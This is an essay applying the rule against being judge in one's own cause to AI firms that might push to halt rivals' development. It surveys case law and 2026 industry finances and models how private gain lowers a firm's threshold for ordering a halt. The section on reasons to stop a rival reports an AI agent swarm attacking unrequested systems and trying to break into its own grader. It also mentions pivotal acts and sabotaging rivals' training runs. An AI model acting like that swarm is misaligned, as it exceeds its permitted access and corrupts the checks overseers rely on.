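# The rule against being judge in one's own cause, applied to AI firms that would stop rivals' AI development

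## The rule and the question it raises for AI firms

Early in 1610 the Court of Common Pleas in London decided Dr Bonham's Case, which English and American lawyers still cite for the rule that no one may be judge in their own cause. The rule, in Latin *nemo iudex in causa sua* (*nemo iudex* for short), first applied to judges. Courts and political writers have since applied it to officials and legislators, and in 2026 it became relevant to AI companies that think a competitor's work is too dangerous to continue and would make money if the competitor stopped.

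### Dr Bonham and the College of Physicians

The College of Physicians governed London medicine under a charter from Henry VIII that Parliament later confirmed. One clause forbade anyone to practise in the city, or within seven miles of it, without the College's licence. The fine was 100 shillings (£5) for every month of practice, which the King and the College shared equally. A separate clause let four censors, whom the College chose each year, punish bad practice with fines and prison.

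Thomas Bonham had a Cambridge doctorate in medicine but no licence. The Centre for Metropolitan History's *BONHAM, Thomas* (2004), an entry in a database of London practitioners, describes his dispute with the College's censors. In April 1606 they examined him, thought his answers beside the point, fined him £5 and warned him to stop practising. Bonham kept practising and missed a hearing in October. In November he returned with a lawyer and said he would practise on his university's authority, whatever the College thought. The censors sent him to prison. Six days later the Court of Common Pleas freed him, and he sued for false imprisonment.

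Chief Justice Sir Edward Coke and two of his fellow judges found for Bonham. According to Coke's report, *Dr. Bonham's Case*, the judgment rested first on a reading of the charter. The charter let the College imprison people for bad practice, but the College had jailed Bonham for unlicensed practice. Coke gave five reasons for this reading, of which the fourth is the famous one. He wrote that the censors "cannot be Judges, Ministers, and parties". They were judges because they gave sentence, ministers because they issued the summons, and parties because they received half the forfeit.

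The College's charter promised it half of the monthly penalty, but Coke held that the fines the censors set on their own authority belonged entirely to the King, and Bonham went to prison without having paid. The College therefore had only a claim on money, which Coke considered a sufficient stake. Retellings of the case tend to say, not quite accurately, that the College pocketed half of Bonham's fines.

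Coke did not have to find that the censors were wrong about Bonham's medicine or that they were acting in bad faith, which they probably were not. When the College lost, it recorded its hope that God would act "lest medicine perishes and quacks triumph", according to the Centre for Metropolitan History. This suggests that the College cared about more than its income. Coke objected to the position the censors occupied. The modern term is structural bias, meaning bias inferred from a decider's position without proof of what the decider thought or intended.

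### Where the rule comes from

Coke was repeating an old idea. *The Right to an Impartial Judge and “Involuntary Recusal”* (Orth, 2023) traces it to the Digest, part of the sixth-century compilation of Roman law, which calls it unfair to make someone judge in his own affairs. Justinian's Codex, from the same compilation, has a whole section on the point. According to *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule, 2012), that section seems to have grown out of a narrower rule that nobody could be a witness for himself.

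English lawyers reached the same conclusion when considering a custom about stray cattle. In the fifteenth century, Sir Thomas Littleton described a manor where the lord could seize any beast that strayed onto his land and keep it until the owner paid whatever damages the lord set. A lord who had lost a halfpenny's worth of grass could demand a hundred pounds. Littleton thought the custom unreasonable, and the common law enforced only reasonable customs.

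England and the United States came to different answers on whether the rule binds a legislature. Coke went on to say that the common law would sometimes hold an Act of Parliament void if it was against "common right and reason", but England did not keep that doctrine. By the 1760s William Blackstone was teaching that if Parliament said in plain words that a man should try his own cause, no court could stop it. In the United States the question was at first disputed. In *Calder v. Bull* (1798) Justice Chase gave a law making a man judge in his own cause as an example of one no legislature could validly pass, while Justice Iredell replied that ideas of natural justice are "regulated by no fixed standard" and that only the Constitution could supply one. Orth shows how the Supreme Court settled the matter in *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), when it put the right to an impartial judge inside the constitutional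 guarantee of due process and cited Dr Bonham's Case.

Iredell's phrase "natural justice" has since come to mean, in the common law, the minimum rules of fair decision. The two main rules are that the decider must be unbiased and that the people affected must have a hearing. Following one does not make up for breaking the other. Bonham had several hearings, and at the last one his lawyer argued about the meaning of the College's statutes, but the people hearing the argument stood to gain money from a ruling against him.

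The usual remedy is recusal, in which a decider withdraws from a case because of an interest or connection that could bias the decision. The case continues, and somebody else decides it. Recusal depends a good deal on the conscience of the person concerned. A party asked two justices of North Carolina's supreme court to step aside from a case about amendments to the state constitution, one of them because the justice's father was a defendant. The court let each justice either decide alone whether to step aside or refer the question to the full court. Orth, who had filed a brief in the case, thinks the court had no power to remove an unwilling justice.

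### What the rule is for

The rule's most obvious purpose is to get decisions right. James Madison wrote in 1787 that a man's interest "would certainly bias his judgment, and, not improbably, corrupt his integrity". If so, disqualifying judges with an interest in a case should mean fewer wrong verdicts.

But accuracy cannot be the rule's only purpose. In 1845 the Court of Queen's Bench held that one interested judge on a panel made its decision void, even if the disinterested judges who voted for it were a majority without him. That is hard to explain by accuracy alone, since the result would have been the same without his vote.

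Thomas Hobbes had already given part of the explanation in a passage of *Leviathan* that Vermeule quotes. Even if an interested man is perfectly fit to judge, fairness gives each side an equal benefit, so if one party may act as judge then the other may too, and the quarrel remains unresolved. Hobbes added that someone who stands to gain from one side's victory has in effect taken a bribe, perhaps one he could not avoid, and "no man can be obliged to trust him". The loser has a reason to accept a neutral judge's decision even if he thinks it mistaken, but no such reason to accept a rival's.

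The rule also protects public confidence in the courts, which matters because people who never appear before a court still have to live under its decisions. American federal law requires a judge to withdraw wherever the judge's impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", a standard based on what an observer could fairly suspect. Courts also use other tests for bias.

### Why anyone would want to stop a rival's AI

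Frontier AI firms build the most capable AI models, and they include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons why all of them should slow down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since the summer, mostly because it was increasingly able to build its own successors, and that this progress could become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the grader that was scoring their work. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a network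 of hijacked machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars of harm. He added that milder incidents of the same sort had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

Amodei asks for pacing, the 2026 term for slowing the rate at which frontier models become more capable. He says outright that this does not mean halting the training of models. But his worry could lead someone to a more drastic position. If a single badly controlled system could do catastrophic damage everywhere, a careful firm gets little protection from its own care, because the disaster may start at another firm. That firm may not feel able to slow down. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thinks the industry's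 competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Someone who accepts all this may conclude that a particular project has to stop whether or not its owners agree.

Writers on AI safety had discussed an extreme version of that thought well before 2026, under the name "pivotal act". *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* defines one as a single, world-changing act that is enough to move humanity from a dangerous path to a safer one. It quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, who had in mind something "powerful enough to prevent any other AGI from destroying the world". (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking.) Some writers use the term more broadly to include acts that leave other developers alone, such as using AI to run copies of human researchers at enormous speed until they solve the safety problem. The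 kind that matters here is a decisive act, probably carried out with advanced AI, that ends the danger from other AI projects. The people who worry most about AI disagree about whether anyone should plan such an act.

A firm could also hold back a rival by means short of a pivotal act. It could sabotage the rival's project, for instance by breaking into its computers and ruining a training run. It could withhold a product the rival depends on, such as access to its own models, or computing power if it sells any. Or it could agree with other firms to slow down together. Amodei's plan includes a step of this kind, in which companies in democratic countries would set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. He concedes that some forms of it are "legally challenging" without government support. An antitrust suit soon followed, alleging that four firms had already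 made an illegal agreement, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

The remaining route, and the popular one in 2026, is to ask a government to act. In June, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) that Amodei wanted the government to block dangerous AI. In their July statement, the employees asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing. In December, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all pleaded for strict limits on the same day.

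### The argument for a bar

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* called Amodei's proposals a route to regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests, and quoted a French technologist who paraphrased them as "please, dear legislators, ban my competition". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei believes what he writes, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and had a stock market listing on the way. He argues that every proposal benefits Anthropic.

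If Karpf is right that Amodei is sincere and stands to benefit, then Amodei is in roughly the same position as the censors in 1606, except that the censors had the power to imprison Bonham and Amodei has so far only made requests. The nemo iudex rule was made for sincere people with a stake in the decision. It supports an objection that doesn't depend on whether the danger is real or the firm is honest, and that can be stated as an argument with four premises. Here, a halting decision is a decision that a particular developer's AI project, or a class of such projects, must stop or slow down.

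1. The nemo iudex rule is sound: no one may decide a case in which they have a disqualifying interest, that is, a stake in the outcome that removes the right to decide, whether or not it changed the decision.
2. A halting decision is the kind of decision the rule covers.
3. The commercial gain that an AI firm would make from a rival's halt is a disqualifying interest.
4. No exception to the rule applies.

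Therefore, an AI firm that would profit from a rival's halt may not decide that the rival must halt.

The "may" in the conclusion is moral as well as legal. Sabotaging a competitor's computers is a crime whoever does it, and the rule isn't needed to establish that. Where the law is unsettled or doesn't cover an action, the argument is meant to give a firm's managers, its staff, or a legislature a reason not to let the firm decide whether to stop a rival.

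Each premise also extends the rule beyond the case that made it famous. The censors summoned a man and sentenced him under a royal charter, whereas an AI firm has no courtroom and usually no public office. The censors' stake was half of a £5 penalty, while a firm would stand to gain customers and investment that might otherwise have gone to its rival. The law has also long recognised a rule of necessity, which lets an interested judge sit when every available judge has the same interest. Someone who thought that no neutral body could act before a dangerous system was finished would invoke that exception first.

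This conclusion still allows action against the rival. In Bonham's case, Coke told the College that it could still recover its £5 for each month of unlicensed practice, provided it sued for the money.

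## Which interests disqualify a judge

Coke thought that a claim to half of a £5 penalty disqualified the College's censors. He did not say how small a stake could be before it stopped mattering, or whether anything besides money would count. Later courts had to answer both questions, and their answers bear on the third premise, that an AI firm's commercial gain from a rival's halt is a disqualifying interest. Their strictest test disqualifies a judge who has any financial stake. The American constitutional test is looser, and the tests for interests other than money leave much to judgment.

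### Any stake at all

The strict test comes from a dispute over a canal. In 1797 the Grand Junction Canal company bought farmland in Hertfordshire for its canal. In 1831 William Dimes bought the manor that included the land, and he persuaded a court that the company's title was defective. He took possession and obstructed the canal with a bar and bricks. When the company sued him in Chancery, the Vice-Chancellor ruled in its favour, and the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, upheld the ruling on appeal.

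Cottenham owned shares in the company worth several thousand pounds, which Dimes did not know. In *Dimes v Proprietors of the Grand Junction Canal* (1852), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed Cottenham's decree because of the shares. It did so even though Lord Campbell said that nobody could suppose they had influenced Cottenham, who had forgotten that he owned them, according to Lord Goff in a later House of Lords judgment (1999). Orth quotes the court's explanation in *Dimes* that it had "again and again" set aside the decisions of lower tribunals for the same reason.

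The Lords held that Cottenham's shares did not invalidate the Vice-Chancellor's original order, so Dimes still had to defeat that order on its merits.

A judge who is shown to be a party to the case or to have a financial interest in its outcome must withdraw, and no court considers whether a reasonable person would have suspected bias. Lawyers call this automatic disqualification. In the same 1999 judgment, Lord Hope gave two examples of how strictly judges had applied the rule. Lord Wensleydale stepped down from a railway company's appeal because he owned shares in the company, although counsel had no objection. In 1919 the House of Lords applied the rule to an arbiter who held a few shares in a railway that was in dispute with the owners of fishing rights. Lord Hope added that the parties can waive the objection, so the disqualification is not fully automatic.

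Federal judges in the United States must follow a similarly strict statute. Section 455 of Title 28 of the US Code requires a judge to withdraw from a case if the judge knows of having a financial interest in one of the parties. It defines a financial interest as ownership of a legal or equitable interest, "however small", so a single share is enough. For other kinds of interest, size matters. Flanagan (2007), in *Scalia, Hamdan and the Principles of Subject Matter Recusal*, quotes a clause under which a judge must withdraw if the outcome could "substantially" affect an interest of the judge or a close relative.

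### The temptation test

Statutes can be stricter than the U.S. Constitution, whose minimum standard comes from a case about a village court in Ohio. During Prohibition the state let village mayors try liquor cases from anywhere in their county, without a jury. The village, North College Hill, had 1,104 inhabitants, while its county, which included Cincinnati, had more than half a million. In under eight months of 1923 the village's "liquor court" collected more than $20,000 in fines. The state took $8,992.50 and the village kept the rest, using part of it to pay the detectives and the prosecutor who brought the cases.

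Mayor Pugh received a regular salary plus costs from each defendant he convicted, but nothing from those he acquitted. When most of the village's voters signed a petition against the ordinance under which the court operated, he replied that he would carry on only if the village needed the money.

Mayor Pugh, acting as judge, convicted a man named Tumey of possessing liquor, fined him $100 and charged him $12 in costs, which Pugh kept. Such costs had earned him about $100 a month, or $696.35 in all. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), Chief Justice Taft held for the U.S. Supreme Court that the trial had denied Tumey due process because Pugh had a "direct, personal, substantial, pecuniary interest" in convicting him.

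Ohio argued that fees of this size were too small to sway a judge. Taft conceded that $12 would doubtless not affect some mayors, but thought this did not matter. He wrote that a procedure is unconstitutional if it offers "a possible temptation to the average man as a judge" to convict on too little evidence, or to fail to hold the balance "nice, clear and true". The test concerns an ordinary person with the mayor's incentives, so Pugh's own character is irrelevant. It also did not help Ohio that the evidence against Tumey was strong and that he had received the minimum fine.

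Taft also objected that Pugh, as mayor, was responsible for the village's finances and so had an official motive to convict. In *Ward v. Monroeville* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court decided that this motive was enough to disqualify a judge, even without any personal payment. The mayor of Monroeville, another Ohio village, had fined a driver $50 for each of two traffic offences and received none of the money himself. But his court supplied between 37% and 51% of the village's revenue each year from 1964 to 1968, and when a new law threatened that income, the village hired a management consultant. The Court thought a mayor who had to balance such a budget might become "partisan to maintain the high level of contribution" from his court. It also held that the driver was entitled to a neutral judge from the start, even if a later court could correct the mayor's errors.

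*Ward* is probably the closer precedent for a company. An executive who owns no shares and draws a fixed salary may still answer to a board for the firm's revenue, much as the mayor answered to the village council. Justice White, dissenting with Justice Rehnquist, would have limited the rule to personal payments. He would not assume that mayors would regularly break their oaths to help a village budget, and he preferred to look for unfairness case by case.

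In 1973 the Court accepted a less direct stake than Pugh's as grounds for disqualification, when it barred a board of optometrists from hearing charges against their competitors. In *Aetna v. Lavoie* (1986) it disqualified a justice of Alabama's supreme court who stood to gain only through a different lawsuit. He had cast the deciding vote to uphold punitive damages against an insurance company while he was the lead plaintiff in a nearly identical suit in a lower court, and his vote made his own claim more valuable.

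### Gratitude to a litigant

In all these cases the judge, or an institution the judge ran, could end up richer. Justice Brent Benjamin of West Virginia had no such financial interest in the dispute behind the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009). In 2002 a jury had ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million to Hugh Caperton and his companies for destroying their business. Massey was certain to appeal, and in 2004 West Virginia held an election for a seat on the court that would hear the appeal.

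Massey's chief executive, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Benjamin win the seat. Of that, $1,000 went to Benjamin's campaign, almost $2.5 million to a political group that opposed the sitting justice, and just over $500,000 to letters and advertisements. The total was three times what Benjamin's own committee spent. Benjamin won by 382,036 votes to 334,301. He refused three times to withdraw from Massey's appeal, and he twice joined a 3-2 majority that threw out the $50 million verdict.

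Benjamin had no financial interest in the verdict, and there was some evidence of his independence. In its brief in *Caperton v. A.T. Massey*, Massey pointed out that he had voted against its affiliates in at least five other cases, including one in which the judgment was almost five times as large. Justice Kennedy, writing for a majority of five, accepted that Benjamin had searched his conscience honestly. He still found a serious risk of bias, because Blankenship's spending was disproportionate to everyone else's, came when the appeal was plainly on its way, and had a significant influence on who would hear it. Kennedy compared this with the old rule, and saw similar grounds to fear bias when "a man chooses the judge in his own cause".

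*Caperton* is relevant because AI firms have mostly asked governments to act. If a firm had paid for much of an official's election campaign and then asked that official to halt its competitor, *Caperton* would be the precedent to cite. But the ruling covers only judges, and Kennedy stressed that most campaign contributions do not disqualify even them.

### Causes and appearances

English law had extended the rule beyond money ten years earlier. In October 1998 British police arrested Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former head of state, at Spain's request on charges that included torture and murder. He claimed immunity for what he had done in office. On 25 November the House of Lords rejected the claim by three votes to two. Amnesty International had joined the case to argue against immunity. Lord Hoffmann, one of the three in the majority, was the unpaid chairman of a company that Amnesty controlled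 and used for its charitable work. Pinochet's lawyers learned of this only after the judgment.

Within a month five other judges had set the decision aside. They gave their reasons in *In re Pinochet* (House of Lords, 1999), usually cited as *Pinochet (No 2)*. Lord Browne-Wilkinson acknowledged that until then only money or property had led to automatic disqualification, which he thought was because most civil suits have an economic side. He reasoned that when a case concerns a cause, a judge who promotes that cause in the same organisation as one of the parties is as much a judge in his own cause as Cottenham was. Lord Goff added that the result did not depend on Hoffmann holding any view about Pinochet's extradition.

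Because the disqualification was automatic, the Lords did not have to consider several facts about Hoffmann's links to Amnesty. His wife had worked there in administrative jobs since 1977. He had also helped to organise an appeal for a new Amnesty building, and Pinochet's own solicitors had given £1,000 to that appeal.

Browne-Wilkinson kept the ruling narrow by resting it on the facts that Amnesty was in effect a party, that it had joined the case to argue for a particular result, and that Hoffmann was a director of a closely allied charity with the same aims. A judge who merely does charitable work may still hear cases that involve charities. By that standard, a strong wish for AI to be safe would not disqualify anyone from deciding whether a project should stop, but running an organisation that was formally asking for the halt probably would.

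He also separated this rule from a second one, which applies to a judge who has nothing to gain but whose conduct or connections arouse suspicion, for instance because a friend is a party. In such cases, English courts had asked whether they themselves saw a "real danger" of bias, while Australian courts had asked whether a fair-minded and informed member of the public would reasonably suspect it. The Lords left the choice between these tests open in *Pinochet (No 2)* and settled it in *Porter v Magill* (2002), a case about the auditor of a London council. English courts now use the test Lord Hope stated there, which is whether a fair-minded and informed observer, having considered the facts, would conclude that there was a real possibility of bias. Flanagan lists courts in Canada, Ireland, New Zealand and South Africa that also treat a reasonable appearance of partiality as enough.

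American federal law disqualifies a judge whose impartiality "might reasonably be questioned", a standard that came out of a dispute about William Rehnquist. As a Justice Department official, he had commented on how the law applied to a pending challenge to the Army's surveillance of civilians. He then joined the Supreme Court, sat in the case in 1972 and cast the fifth vote for the Army. The American Bar Association responded with a new canon of conduct, and in 1974 Congress wrote it into section 455. Rehnquist later told the Senate that under the new statute there would probably have been a very strong ground for disqualifying him.

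Flanagan thinks Justice Scalia broke the same provision in 2006. Less than three weeks before the Court heard a Guantanamo prisoner's case, Scalia told a Swiss audience that captured combatants had never had a right to a jury trial in civil courts. He heard the case anyway, and dissented when the Court ruled for the prisoner. (Flanagan had helped with a brief supporting the prisoner.) The objection is to a closed mind, so it could also apply to an AI executive who had already announced that a particular competitor was too dangerous to continue, even if the executive's firm stood to gain nothing.

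### Actual, apparent and structural bias

Actual bias is a judge's real leaning towards one side. Apparent bias exists when a reasonable observer who knew the facts would suspect such a leaning, whether or not the judge has one. Structural bias follows from the judge's position alone, as it did for Pugh, whose pay depended on convictions. The same judge may show all three, but each requires different proof. A challenger needs evidence of the judge's state of mind to prove actual bias, while the village ordinance that set Pugh's pay may be enough to prove structural bias.

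None of the leading cases rested on actual bias. Browne-Wilkinson wrote that Hoffmann had not been guilty of bias "of any kind". In *Caperton*, Kennedy explained that courts avoid the question because judges can misread their own motives, and because their self-examination is private, so another court can't easily check it. A rule that relied on self-examination would give no protection against a judge who was sincerely mistaken. Redish and Marshall likewise argue in *Adjudicatory Independence and the Values of Procedural Due Process* (1986) that fixed preventive rules are needed because a judge's independence is difficult to secure case by case. They would tolerate a potential source of bias only where removing it would severely burden the institution.

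An AI firm therefore could not answer the objection by publishing every internal message about a competitor. If none of them mentioned market share, that would be good evidence against actual bias, but it would not change the firm's stake in the outcome.

### Interests too remote or too widely shared

If every conceivable stake disqualified a judge, few judges would be left. A judge who fines someone adds to public funds and so, in theory, lowers the judge's own taxes. The old common law could disqualify a judge even for a stake of this kind. English parishes supported their own poor out of a local tax, and two justices of the peace could order a pauper's removal from a parish. If one of the two lived in the parish removing the pauper, the order was illegal, because he paid that tax.

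American courts at first followed this rule and kept taxpayers from judging suits against their own cities, but judges and legislatures came to find it impractical, as the U.S. Supreme Court described in *Tumey*. In one much-cited case, a visitor to Charleston objected that the city's judge shared in any fine he imposed, which could be up to $20. The judge's portion was presumably a fraction of a cent, and the South Carolina court replied that the city had many thousands of members and that working out his portion would trouble "a most eminent calculator". Taft accepted such rulings and said that remoteness of interest was generally a matter for legislatures, but he did not think that $12 from each conviction was remote.

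A year later, in *Dugan v. Ohio* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court held that another Ohio mayor's relation to his city's finances was too remote to suggest bias. The mayor of Xenia received the same salary whether he convicted or acquitted, and he was one of five commissioners who ran the city together with a manager. The Court later ruled against Monroeville's mayor because he had wide executive powers and supervised the village's affairs himself. It drew a similar distinction in *Lavoie*, where the justice with his own lawsuit had to withdraw but his colleagues did not, although they might have had a slight interest as members of a class of policyholders suing their insurers.

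These exclusions rest on two ideas that often apply together. A very small interest is unlikely to affect anyone's judgment, and an interest that everybody has gives no reason to prefer another judge. (Where the shared interest is large, the rule of necessity applies.) The second idea helps an AI firm to some extent. If a rival's project really might cause a catastrophe, the firm's managers want to survive it, but so does everyone else, so that wish cannot disqualify them. But the firm may also gain the rival's customers when the project stops, and the second idea does not excuse that interest because the public as a whole does not share it.

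### Can judges apply the test consistently?

Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the four dissenters in *Caperton*, thought the majority had replaced a clear rule with one nobody could apply. He listed 40 questions the new rule left open, such as how much money is too much and whether it matters that the judge has often voted against the supporter. He also asked what happens if a trade association did the spending, or if the supporter is not a party but the case raises a regulatory issue that matters greatly to its business. Roberts expected a stream of mostly groundless accusations against judges, and thought they would damage public confidence more than an occasional failure to withdraw.

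As an example, he cited the Court's 1989 decision to extend the ban on double punishment to some civil penalties. The Court said then that the new rule was for "the rare case", but eight years later, after a wave of novel claims, it abandoned the rule as unworkable.

Kennedy replied that the facts in *Caperton* were extreme, and that neither side had found a similar case. Earlier rulings, including *Ward*, had raised similar questions without flooding the courts, and judges had been able to apply them to less extreme facts. He also expected the constitutional test to come up rarely, since almost every state had a stricter code of conduct. Esenberg, in *If You Speak Up, Must You Stand Down*, sees more potential for mischief than Kennedy did, particularly in prominent cases before courts with several judges, where removing one judge might change the result. But he doubts that the Court meant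 to create an aggressive recusal regime.

Roberts's criticism is strongest for interests like gratitude, which have no obvious unit of measurement, but he did not extend it to money. He called the rule against a direct, personal and substantial financial interest "relatively straightforward" and gave Tumey's trial as an example of a violation. The argument against AI firms therefore does not need *Caperton* if a firm's gain from a competitor's halt is financial, direct and substantial. If the gain is speculative or spread thinly across a whole industry, the firm's position is closer to that of the mayor of Xenia.

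## What an AI firm gains when a rival is stopped

When a rival has to stop, an AI firm may win the rival's customers, keep a technical lead for longer and see its shares rise. If the rival's project was as dangerous as the firm feared, the firm's staff also survive, along with everyone else. The third premise, that commercial gain from a rival's halt is a disqualifying interest, depends on how large and direct that gain is, and on keeping it separate from the wish to survive.

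### Revenue, shares and the technical lead

The U.S. Supreme Court thought $12 a conviction enough to tempt a village mayor, and frontier AI firms deal in sums about a billion times larger. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter alone (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). OpenAI's revenue for that quarter rose nearly 50% to $10 billion (The Information, *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*). But at the end of November its annualized revenue was about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier, and its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*). A firm that far behind its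 projections would benefit from gaining a rival's customers.

The share values are larger still. In November Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. Together with a private sale of stock, this raised about $119.5 billion before expenses (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*, 2026). Anthropic ended its first day of trading, 19 November, worth roughly $1.75 trillion, while SpaceX, which owns Musk's AI business, was worth about $1.95 trillion (ABC News, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026). Alphabet, Google's parent, was worth $3.3 trillion (Kommersant, *После IPO Anthropic занял седьмое место среди самых дорогих компаний мира*, 2026). OpenAI is not listed, but it reportedly raised $11 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, 2026).

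A 1% rise in Anthropic's value at that first close would have been worth $17.5 billion, more than its revenue for the whole third quarter. Share prices move on expectations, so Anthropic's owners could profit on the day a rival stopped, before any customer had changed supplier. Those owners include the people who would make the decision. Oreskovic expected the sale to make billionaires of many employees and early investors, particularly the seven co-founders, who control the company according to *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026). The co-founders therefore have a personal stake, like Mayor Pugh's, and responsibility for the firm's income, like the mayor of Monroeville's. Alphabet's managers have a more diluted interest, since most of what Alphabet owns is not a frontier AI business.

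The technical lead is harder to value. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and SpaceX but warned that the lead "could be fleeting", particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI. Stopping Anthropic's closest rival would make the lead last longer. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's stock market filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its AI learns to build its own successors. If that is right, stopping a rival that was about to build such an AI first would remove a threat to Anthropic's whole business. Karpf notes that Anthropic was boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion, so even a slightly better chance of dominating it would be worth a great deal.

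Dario Amodei values the lead for another reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that a successful company can get its competitors to copy its safety practices, and that this works better when that company is ahead. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He also says that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue, or a good part of its commercial lead, for its mission. He may well want the lead partly for the public's benefit, but the shareholders would still profit from it.

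### Whether the gain is direct

These gains depend largely on the halted firm's customers moving to other suppliers, which they seem willing to do. Ramp, a company that handles corporate cards and bills for more than 70,000 American businesses, publishes figures on which AI firms they pay. *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Anthropic had almost 44% of that market in July and OpenAI almost 40%, and describes businesses as ready to switch between the two with each new model. The figures leave out many large enterprises and lean towards technology companies. Nolan reported that Anthropic's five biggest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, which comes to roughly $8 billion. A competitor that signed all five could gain that much business.

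The only real test so far has been a small one. In June 2026 the US government forbade foreign nationals to use Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline to comply. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, expected the ban to help Anthropic if it had any effect. Anthropic had won the most business customers in the month when the Defense Department labelled it a supply-chain risk, and Kharazian thought a model became more attractive when officials found it too dangerous to use. *政府“禁令”反成“背书”？*, a Chinese report by 董, includes this prediction and also explains that Ramp's customers were mostly paying for Anthropic's older Opus models, which stayed on sale.

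Anthropic's share rose from 41% in May to almost 44% in July, while OpenAI's hardly changed. By August OpenAI was growing faster among these customers. According to Сизов, Kharazian credited OpenAI's good new model, and thought Fable 5 had disappointed partly because of its price and partly because of data-storage requirements regulators had imposed.

OpenAI had little time to exploit the ban. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two weeks after the ban began, the government asked OpenAI to restrict its own new model to approved customers. A firm that encourages officials to stop a competitor may be the next one they restrict.

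An AI firm's gain from a brief ban on two products is doubtful. It would more likely gain from a halt that kept a rival from training new models for a year, because the rival's existing models would fall behind and its customers would have a growing reason to leave. That gain looks direct enough to disqualify the firm from deciding on the halt. The customers may never come, but the test in *Tumey* concerns temptation at the time of the decision, and an executive who expects to win them is already tempted.

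Some firms would both gain and lose. Google competes with Anthropic, but it was also one of seven partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting stock, Oreskovic reported. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, according to Nolan. If Anthropic had to stop, Google might gain users but lose money on its shares and its marketplace. Having interests on both sides would not qualify Google as a judge. The federal statute disqualifies a judge who owns any share in a party, whichever way the share might sway the judge.

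### Survival and other shared interests

The rule's exception for widely shared interests covers the wish to survive, but not a firm's interest in gaining a rival's customers. The halt may even leave members of the public worse off, if they use the rival's products or pay higher prices once the rival is gone.

AI firms also share some interests with one another but not with the public. For example, a disaster at one firm might lead legislators to restrict all of them and investors to sell their shares. Because the public doesn't share that worry, the firms cannot rely fully on the exclusion for interests shared with the public. However, a firm avoids the backlash only if the halt prevents a disaster, whereas it may gain the rival's customers even if the project was harmless. This difference matters more than how many people share the interest.

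### How the gain changes the decision

Suppose that a halt has a probability *p* of averting a harm *H*, and that it causes the world a net loss *C* in products, research and competition, which already includes the rival's loss and the firm's gain. An impartial decider orders the halt when *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. A firm that would make a private gain *G*, and counts it separately, orders the halt when *pH* + *G* > *C*, which lowers its threshold for *p* to (*C* − *G*)/*H*.

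Suppose, using invented numbers in arbitrary units, that halting the project costs 100 (*C*), the harm it might cause is 10,000 (*H*), and the firm gains 40 from the halt (*G*). The impartial decider halts the project if the probability of harm is above 1%, and the firm halts it above 0.6%, so they disagree only between those two figures. At 0.8%, for instance, the halt would avert an expected harm of 80 at a cost of 100, so the world would lose 20. The firm would still halt the project because its gain of 40 exceeds that loss.

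It is tempting to reply that the stakes dwarf the profits, since nobody would weigh a few customers against a catastrophe. But a larger harm lowers both thresholds in the same proportion:

| Harm averted (*H*) | Impartial threshold | Threshold of a firm that gains 40 | Upper limit on the world's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.6% | 40 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.06% | 40 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.006% | 40 |

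The firm's threshold is lower by the fraction *G*/*C*, the profit divided by the cost of the halt. This fraction is 40% here, and it does not depend on *H*, the size of the catastrophe.

The reply is still partly right. The gap between the thresholds narrows from 0.4 percentage points in the first row to 0.004 in the last. If *p* were equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%, it would hardly ever fall inside such a narrow gap, and the firm and the impartial decider would nearly always agree. But if the plausible values are spread evenly over orders of magnitude, for example from one in a hundred to one in a million, *p* is as likely to fall inside the gap in the last row as in the first.

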